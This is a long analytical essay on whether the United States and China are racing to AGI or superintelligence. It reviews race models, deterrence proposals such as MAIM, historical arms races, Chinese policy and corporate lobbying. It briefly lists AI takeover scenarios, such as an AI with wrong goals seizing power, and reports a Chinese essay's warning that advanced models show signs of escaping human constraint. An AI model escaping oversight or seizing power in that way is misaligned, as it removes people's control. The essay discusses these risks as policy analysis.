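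Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treated talk of an AI race as a danger separate from that of an actual race. Developers who think they are in a race may cut corners on safety and governance, and governments that think so may be readier for conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the rhetoric also reflected real changes, such as competition for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. They wanted researchers to look for other ways of describing AI development that would encourage cooperation.

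### The argument for racing

The case for racing has four premises: that a decisive system is feasible soon, that the first country to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a rival is trying to build it, and that the rival's victory would be worse than the added risk of haste. Most people who make this argument are thinking of the United States racing China.

Those who think such a system is close often expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and speeds up its own improvement. Mateusz objects that nobody knows what would start this process or where it would stop, and that the longer the project takes, the more likely unforeseen events are to decide who wins. An advocate of racing can reply that a modest chance of a huge loss justifies starting now, as it does for other preparations that take years. Progress since 2024 supports this reply. But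 when Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang said in 2026 that AGI had arrived, no country gained power over the rest. If they were right, the prize must be something beyond AGI, presumably superintelligence, and the advocate needs evidence about when that will come.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even superintelligence would not give one country power over all the others. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities even after its own army has lost. To escape that threat, a country with superintelligence would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear forces in one surprise attack or stop nearly every bomb. The attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody could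 test together beforehand. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. But he notes that if we assume AI could have any power we can imagine, no policy would protect anybody, and a country could hardly trust its own government with it. An advocate of racing might argue that even a smaller lead would be valuable, for instance in a war over Taiwan, and Fearon accepts that early users of AI might win battles and take less important territory. A smaller lead justifies only a smaller risk, though, and people who would risk catastrophe to avoid domination by a rival need not accept the same risk to avoid a disadvantage in a regional war.

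The evidence that China was racing to AGI was thin when the commission made its recommendation, and Mateusz warns that an American crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to beat. Advocates usually answer that China would race anyway. They could also argue that a government can change its intentions faster than its rival can build data centres, so a country that waits for proof may wait too long. But Chinese officials can reason the same way about the United States, so two countries that would both prefer to avoid a race can end up in one.

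The remaining claim is that a rival's victory would be worse than the risks of haste. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophes that racing makes more likely: an AI with the wrong goals takes power; a small group uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else; a rival starts a war to prevent either outcome; rapid changes damage one institution after another until society collapses; or people gradually hand so many decisions to AI that they lose control. These dangers depend on different assumptions, so an argument against one does not refute the others. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may soon use them as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research. This is a good reason to build capable systems, but it gives developers little reason to hurry, because hurrying leaves researchers less time to learn from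 each system before the next one arrives.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing, describes a hypothetical American government that is 90% sure it could control a superintelligence. This government thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it considers a superintelligence under Chinese control as bad as one under nobody's control. Racing then carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, and holding back carries a 20% risk. A government that cares above all about its own survival will therefore race. It would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, or if haste raised the chance of losing control of its own to above 20%.

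### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much competition could increase the risk from haste. Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI. Its AI works with probability *s*, the safety level it chose, and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

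A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both teams know this, and enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues show that the stronger team wins and that its safety equals the gap in capability divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Team A's safety is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, and its score, which is capability minus safety, is 0.2. Team B could beat that only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, which would make winning worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting team A win is worth 0.3 to team B, because it gives team B a 60% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5. So team B has no reason to cut further, and team A can't add precautions without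 losing.

If enmity rises to 1, team B has nothing to gain from team A's success and drops all its precautions. Team A must cut its safety to 0.3 to keep up, and the risk of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. If team B's capability were also 0.7 instead of 0.5, the risk would be 90%. Team A wins in every case, but its victory is more dangerous when its rival is hostile and close to it in capability.

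This helps explain why teams can be safer when they know less. Suppose capabilities range from 0 to 2, enmity is 1, and neither team knows even its own capability. If both choose complete safety, each has an even chance of winning, worth 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but its AI would work only 90% of the time, so its expected payoff would fall to 0.494. So neither team cuts its safety, and there is no disaster. If both teams then learn both capabilities, the gap will be less than 1 in three cases out of four, and in those cases the leader will have to give up some safety to stay ahead.

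The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Range of capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams cut safety less when capabilities vary widely, because doing so is less likely to change who wins. They also cut it less when enmity is lower. Teams that know neither their own capability nor their rival's are safest in every case compared, but when enmity is low, teams that know both can be safer than teams that know only their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak, because it must assume its rival may be stronger.

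More competitors usually make matters worse. With five teams instead of two, the 0% in the top row becomes 60%. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. In that case the weak teams are the reckless ones, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Today's companies publish their models' test results and can see roughly who is ahead, so they are probably closer to the case in which teams know each other's capabilities. But Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, and research is seldom so predictable.

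Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped that assumption. In their version, a country that is ahead is more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness determines how much more likely. With a lead of 0.1, a country wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. Races tend to be more dangerous when decisiveness is high, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves a country's chance of winning.

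Emery-Xu and colleagues found that countries compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut their precautions when they learn that they are close. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is high, above about 6 in the example they plot, and is safer below that level. They also found that if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, both sides take fewer precautions, because each country's care protects it from only part of the danger.

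Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with historical cases. The United States gave its satellite programme a low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, then hurried and launched its own satellite within four months. South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971 and had six by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and they did not start programmes in response. These cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases do not show how often secrecy prevents a race.

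Secrecy may also increase the risk of war. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is a long stretch before AGI in which governments misjudge each other's progress, and that faster and more open development could shorten it. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the problem, because companies in a hurry already cut corners. Kreps is worried about miscalculation between governments, while Brundage is worried mainly about unsafe systems. Publishing test results could reassure generals while pushing engineers to take more risks.

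### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Armstrong's teams are already in the race, but whether two countries would enter one depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the following payoffs to show how advocates of racing see the choice. The first number in each cell is country A's payoff, and only the order of the numbers matters.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
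|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A gets more by racing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Reassurance does not help, because a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still race.

Katzke and Futerman think the real situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their payoffs are:

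| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B races, A gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Both racing and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes, and which one the countries reach depends on their beliefs about each other. A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two. Katzke and Futerman are right that even a mild preference for mutual restraint creates a trust dilemma, but when the preference is mild, much less suspicion is enough to start a race.

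Katzke and Futerman argue from the racing argument's own premises that winning alone would be worth little. If superintelligence would defeat any army, rivals have a strong reason to attack before anyone completes it, and it would be extremely dangerous to its makers if they lost control. The makers are more likely to lose control if it improves very quickly, which it must do to be decisive, since otherwise rivals would catch up or intervene in time. Whoever controls it would also have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, so an American project meant to protect democracy could end it, especially if a few people built it quickly and in secret.

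*The Manhattan Trap* therefore makes it hard to argue that superintelligence is powerful enough to justify a race yet safe enough to build in one, but it does not show that one country should stop alone. Most of these dangers would also follow from a rival's superintelligence, so a government that is sure its rival will race has to compare two bad outcomes, as in the example with the 10% and 20% risks. Racing is self-defeating only compared with mutual restraint, which requires each side to be able to check on the other.

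Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), at the American research organisation RAND, worked out what determines which of the two dilemmas countries face in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose being first to AGI is worth 100 and being second 20. If both countries go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and can expect 60. If only one speeds up, its chance of being first rises to 70% and its expected payoff to 76, but its haste harms both countries because the resulting AGI is more dangerous. Speeding up alone is therefore worthwhile if the harm to the faster country is below 16.

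If haste costs both countries 10, a country that speeds up alone gets 66 instead of the 60 it would get if both held back. Both therefore speed up and end up with 50, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If haste costs 30, speeding up alone brings only 46, so two countries that trust each other can stay at 60. In Abraham and colleagues' general model, a country does better by speeding up alone when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than the shared cost of haste. Here *A* and *B* are the values of being first and second, and *x* is the chance that a country which holds back alone will still be first. Governments that believe in a decisive strategic advantage think *A* is far larger than *B*, and that belief can create a prisoner's dilemma even if it is false.

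Even if the danger lowers its payoff by 30, a country that expects its rival to speed up will do the same, because it gets 30 by joining in and 14 by holding back. This result assumes that the danger is the same whether one country hurries or both do. If the second country's haste lowered the payoff by another 30, joining in would bring 0, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did. A government that fears its rival therefore needs to estimate how much danger its own haste would add. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, it often adds a great deal, because a leader who fears a close rival cuts its precautions.

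Whether countries race also depends on how soon they expect AGI. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, in each of which AGI may arrive. Until it does, they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Suppose each round is a year and, as in the example with a cost of 10, speeding up alone brings a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a country will hold back if doing so earns it at least 0.67 more per year than racing. At a 50% chance, holding back has to earn at least 6 more per year. Countries that would hold back if they thought AGI was decades away can therefore end up racing if they think it is near.

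Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries share an understanding of the risks and can check what their rivals are doing. They do not estimate the payoffs, so their model cannot show which dilemma the United States and China are in. It also omits the possibility that coming second might be better because the follower could copy the leader's work and avoid its mistakes.

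### How a system nobody has can invite an attack

A country that thinks it is losing could also try to stop its rival by force. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, calls this a preventive attack. It could involve missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage of power stations or the assassination of researchers. Mueller argues that the decision to attack depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on how close it actually is. So even if Fearon is right that no AI will overcome nuclear deterrence, a government that believes otherwise might still attack.

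A rival that wants to stop a superintelligence has to attack before it exists, because if the system really were decisive, nobody could stop its owner afterwards. According to Katzke and Futerman, a nuclear power might gamble that a limited strike on American data centres would lead only to a limited war, and prefer that risk to permanent defeat. Weak security would let rivals steal the American models and keep up, erasing the lead, but good security would give them more reason to attack.

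Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a country might race without much risk of war, and doubt all three. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing and the country would not need to beat them. It might keep the project secret, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

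In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, each country would have little reason to seek sole control of superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project by hacking it or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres.

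One weakness of the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a nuclear power retaliates after a visible attack, while under MAIM a country would have to decide when a rival's project was getting too close to AGI and act before it had harmed anyone. Mueller expects that outsiders will find it hard to follow progress towards AGI precisely. If the limit were clear, a rival would know how far it could safely go, but a vague limit would make mistakes more likely. Mueller also notes that governments can protect their AI projects by hiding them, spreading them across many sites and hardening them against attack. Each of these measures would make sabotage, which MAIM depends on, less effective.

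Mueller also worries that some kinds of sabotage are cheap and hard to trace. That makes the threat believable, but it also tempts a country to attack when it is only mildly concerned, since its victim may never find out who was responsible. A country that is behind might gladly lose its own AI project if the leader lost a better one, so fear of that loss may not restrain it either. Brundage would prefer a coalition to threaten force only in extreme cases, when someone had broken well-defined safety standards. Governments would then know how to avoid an attack.

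Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to such critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They argue that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy, and that the useful task is to make those threats less likely to lead to war. This is a good reply if their prediction is right. But China might prefer to let American companies develop the technology first and then copy them, as Mueller suggests, so it would want their work to continue. In that case, an American doctrine of sabotage might create a danger that didn't exist before.

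The United States could also try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how it might show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it could. They present this as self-interest, because a war with China would do the United States terrible harm even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes gave up trying to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war in order to make one less likely.

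Such a promise is hard to believe because an aggressive government would say the same things as a peaceful one until it had the AI, and then break its word. The usual remedy is to ensure that leaders would be punished for breaking the promise, for instance by having them make it in public, but American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary. Any penalty that seems large today may also look trivial to a country about to dominate the world. Even if today's leaders are sincere, others will replace them, and a government's aims may change once it has so much power.

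Patell and Guest therefore also look for "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make an attack on other countries' survival difficult or impossible. The United States might use hardware that prevented its AI systems from acquiring certain capabilities, though some of the ideas they discuss depend on technology that does not exist yet. Other measures could start sooner. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and the government could change its rules on who may use powerful AI and who may start a war. Although private companies build these systems, rivals may not see much difference between the companies and the state. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

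It is easier to persuade a rival to hold back if it is uncertain that the other side will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 30% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy their state. Together, these put the risk at 6%. If the leaders would consider war only above 5%, American promises would need to lower the 40% figure only to just over 33%. If they were certain that the United States would gain the advantage, the promises would have to lower that figure to 5%. Patell and Guest add that a rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does.

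## Mistaken races in the past, and whether China is racing to AGI

The case for racing assumes a rival is trying to build the same system. American experts assumed this about Germany during the Second World War and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s. Both rivals were dangerous, but neither was racing as the Americans feared.

### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933 and kept it secret for years because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom, and Szilard began to fear that Germany would build the bomb first. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that Szilard had helped to draft. It warned that such bombs were possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Roosevelt approved an atomic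 programme in October 1941. This grew into the Manhattan Project, which cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.

Germany had physicists working on uranium, but in June 1942 its leaders decided against a full programme. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the factories needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The United States Army was only then setting up the Manhattan Project, and the first American chain reaction came that December. Nearly all of the American effort therefore took place after Germany had dropped out of the race.

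The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* concludes that the Manhattan Project was not needed to deter Hitler and did not deter him, but it did bring forward the arrival of nuclear weapons. The project also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union, whose spies stole its secrets. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949, years before American analysts had expected.

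The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he wanted the Allies to be able to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies. Rotblat also concluded that if the Americans needed this long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. He stayed because, as the biography *Joseph Rotblat* quotes him, he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut". Towards the end of 1944 it became clear that the Germans had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, no other scientist left the project on moral grounds at that point.

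Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought these people were a minority, and most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use what they made.

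Few of them could have learned from Rotblat's example, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The chief did this even though he conceded that his thick dossier accusing Rotblat of spying was worthless. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife. By then the project had new purposes and many people's work depended on it, so it could continue without the fear that had started it.

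### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November the Gaither Report, a secret study for President Eisenhower, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead. The supposed Soviet lead became known as the missile gap. The Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1961 at the latest, and thousands later in the decade. Several hundred might have been enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back.

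Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem. He was in his late twenties and didn't join RAND's generous pension plan, because he didn't expect to live long enough to draw on it. In 1961, according to his memoir, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four ICBMs, all at one site. The United States had about forty. A declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, still far below the hundreds that analysts had predicted.

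The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Ellsberg thought the most important point was that the Soviets could have built many more missiles in those years and had chosen not to. That made it hard to believe they were preparing a surprise attack or pursuing world conquest.

The Army and Navy had doubted the gap all along, but officials sidelined their lower estimates. The Air Force, which gave some of the highest estimates, would also operate most of the new missiles. When the better estimate arrived in 1961, officials classified it above top secret, so most people arguing about the gap could not see it. That October, a senior defence official announced that the United States was far ahead, but the country did not slow its missile programme.

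### Whether it was reasonable to race

Both stories suggest that a government should find out whether its rival is racing before it starts racing, and keep checking afterwards. They also give experts a reason to be careful when secrecy stops them from comparing evidence. Experts have more influence than they may think. Without physicists to argue for the bomb and then build it, the United States would probably not have had one by 1945.

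The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists grants that American scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. Germany had excellent physicists and was ruled by Hitler, so even a small chance of a German bomb was frightening. Late in life, Einstein called signing the letter to Roosevelt a great mistake, but added that the danger from Germany had given him some justification.

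This defence is strong for 1942, weaker for the end of 1944 and weaker still for the missile gap. By the end of 1944, Rotblat could see that the reason for building the bomb had gone. In the case of the missile gap, parts of the American government had given lower estimates of Soviet missile numbers for years, and satellites were photographing Soviet territory from August 1960. A race that is reasonable at the start can become unreasonable as evidence comes in, and the organisations running it have little incentive to look for that evidence.

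### When the rival was real

Opponents of racing can cite mistaken races, but some races have been real. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, American officials argued over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Robert Oppenheimer and the other scientists on the main advisory committee recommended against a crash programme. President Truman went ahead in January 1950, and the United States exploded its first full-scale device in November 1952. The Soviets tested a smaller weapon with some fusion fuel in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

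This time the fear was justified. Soviet physicists had been working seriously on designs since 1948, before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of the bomb's main designers, later wrote that American restraint would not have stopped Stalin, who would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness.

Even so, having a real rival did not determine how fast the United States needed to move. Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the country could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb, because its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs would have protected it while it caught up. The Soviet effort was also not wholly independent of the American one, since spies' reports of American research contributed to Soviet interest in the hydrogen bomb.

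The United States announced in 1969 that it was ending its biological weapons programme, and destroyed its stocks. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and partly for that reason they secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. They were wrong about the United States, but an American official who concluded in the 1970s that nobody was racing would also have been wrong. We can't use these cases to estimate how often a feared race turns out to be imaginary, because writers choose them for their lessons. They do show that people sometimes imagine a race and sometimes miss a real programme, and that both mistakes can be very dangerous.

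### What the Chinese government is aiming for

Chinese companies compete with each other and with American companies to build capable models. For this to be a race between states, the Chinese government would have to gather money, computers and researchers to reach AGI before the United States does, and there is not much sign that it is doing so.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a U.S. House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will improve manufacturing, health care, education and much else, and that AGI is not their goal. *China is running multiple AI races*, which Chan wrote for Brookings, describes Chinese companies competing to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put them into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but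 U.S. companies are* likewise calls the story of an escalating race to AGI between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading".

Chinese companies' spending is consistent with China not racing to AGI. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. But China also has less capital and fewer advanced chips, and these limits may explain the low spending. They may also explain Chinese labs' focus on efficiency, since a lab that is short of chips has to use them carefully whether it wants to build AGI or consumer products.

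Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is more informative, because Beijing had a choice. When the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect China's own chipmakers. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world within a few years would have bought every chip it could get. Limiting imports makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest and cares about its domestic industry.

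Chan argues that if China has something like a Manhattan Project, it is in chips. Beijing set out ambitious plans for its chip industry in 2014, and American export controls, especially those of October 2022, turned these plans into an urgent national effort. Nvidia sold more than 90% of the AI chips in China before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41% of the market. American officials imposed the controls partly because they worried about AGI. The controls have slowed Chinese labs for now, but they have also spurred China to build the industry it would need for a later race.

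China's official documents are harder to interpret. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 promises to explore ways of developing 通用人工智能, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or "AGI". Transformer reads the phrase as cautious and uncommitted. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that it probably means AGI here, because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately. Qian's reading is more convincing, but a promise to explore ways of developing AGI is much weaker than a programme to build it first, and the phrase does not appear in the plan's executive summary.

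### What Chinese labs are doing

Government plans alone don't show the full extent of Chinese interest in AGI. Qian lists company founders and leading scientists who name AGI as their goal, including the heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. In April 2025 the computer scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng thinks AGI requires machines that can cope with physical surroundings and with people, as well as process data.

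Many Chinese researchers think that AGI will need a body. They imagine a model that predicts how the world will respond, acts through a robot and learns from the result. American labs mostly expect a faster route, in which AI writes the code and does the research that produce its successor. China's factories and robots will be a big advantage if the Chinese researchers are right, but its shortage of chips will hurt it more if the American labs are.

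Some Chinese labs are also taking the American route of using AI to automate AI research. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into training and had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which other Chinese companies regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither called this recursive self-improvement, the usual American term. Qian thinks they weren't hiding anything, because automating research is useful whatever a company believes about AGI, and in China it is more natural to describe it in terms of the government's plans for AI adoption.

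By November 2026 some of them were using the term openly. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu (also called Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". It suggests that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. That difference would matter, because the argument that the winner could dominate the world depends on superintelligence.

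So some people in China are trying to build AGI. But Qian, who takes these ambitions as seriously as anyone, describes Beijing as curious about AGI rather than convinced by it, and sees the movement as coming from scientists and companies. The government could still adopt the project quickly if Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI would decide who ruled the world, because laboratories would already have done much of the groundwork.

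### The export controls and the Qiushi essay

In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. One of their reasons was that neither country showed the level of secrecy and technology controls that had marked the nuclear arms race. On 16 October, China proposed new technology controls.

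The draft would ban the export of 14 technologies and restrict 26 more, in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The commerce ministry called it routine and said it was not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Rong (荣, 2026) explains the thresholds in *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球*, an article from the magazine South Reviews. The draft would restrict exports of a model's core technology if the model had used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the ten most capable in the world. It would also restrict agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if, for example, they could reliably break a job into 20 or more steps.

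Rong traces the draft partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The draft would make it harder for other companies to leave in the same way. It would still allow foreigners to use Chinese AI through apps or pay to connect their own software to it.

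Most importantly, the draft exempts technology that companies have already published. Kimi K3, an open model with more than 2 trillion parameters, would remain free for anyone to download, including American rivals and the American military. ERNIE 5.0, which is about as large but closed, would be covered. A government trying to win a race for world domination would be unlikely to let its companies give away some of their best models, so the draft looks more like an attempt to keep valuable companies in China than an attempt at secrecy like the Manhattan Project's. Chinese companies might stop publishing their models if they caught up, because their rivals would then have more to learn from them.

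A month later *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing Yuan 青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

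The tone had changed since June. In 红旗文稿's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published that month on *Qiushi*'s website, one contributor insisted that AI was only a new tool of production, and that panic about machines replacing humans could lead to strategic misjudgement. But different writers wrote the two pieces, and the November essay may represent the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Chinese officials had also taken the danger seriously before November. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

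The essay is not evidence of a race. Qing Yuan says that no country can handle these dangers alone, calls for international governance, and complains about countries that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. However, the essay weakens the reassuring argument that China will not race because its leaders have never heard of an intelligence explosion. Officials who believe one is possible have reason to fear both the explosion itself and US control of it. Which fear has more influence on Chinese policy may depend on what the United States does.

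### How companies used the race in lobbying

American companies have been warning about a race with China for years. According to Transformer, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars from the American government for OpenAI in 2017, and told intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead.

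In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

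Politicians in both American parties describe AI as a race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing in May 2025 at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic has argued that the United States will stay ahead by keeping advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued that America wins by selling its technology to the world. If companies can use the same race to justify whatever suits their business, politicians should be slow to accept their claims about what winning requires.

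But their motives can't show that the race is imaginary. Some of the people who spread the idea in Washington had no chips or models to sell. They worked on catastrophic risk and sincerely feared that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and several of them helped design the 2022 export controls. Critics of the idea also draw on overlapping work. Transformer's article draws on a paper that its author wrote with the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work too, so the conclusion they all share should count as fewer than three separate findings.

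The story of a race may also be affecting China. The first line of the American AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, says the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. That month, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people arguing for safety measures in China. This is one person's remark, but it describes how an imagined race could become real.

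### How to tell a real race from an imagined one

The best evidence that a government is racing to AGI is an action it would take if it were racing and would be unlikely to take otherwise. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the Chinese government is secretly racing, and the government then publishes a plan that does not mention AGI. A government racing in secret would not advertise it, so the plan is weak evidence against a race. If such a plan is 80% likely without a race and 50% likely with one, the analyst should lower the estimate only to 21%.

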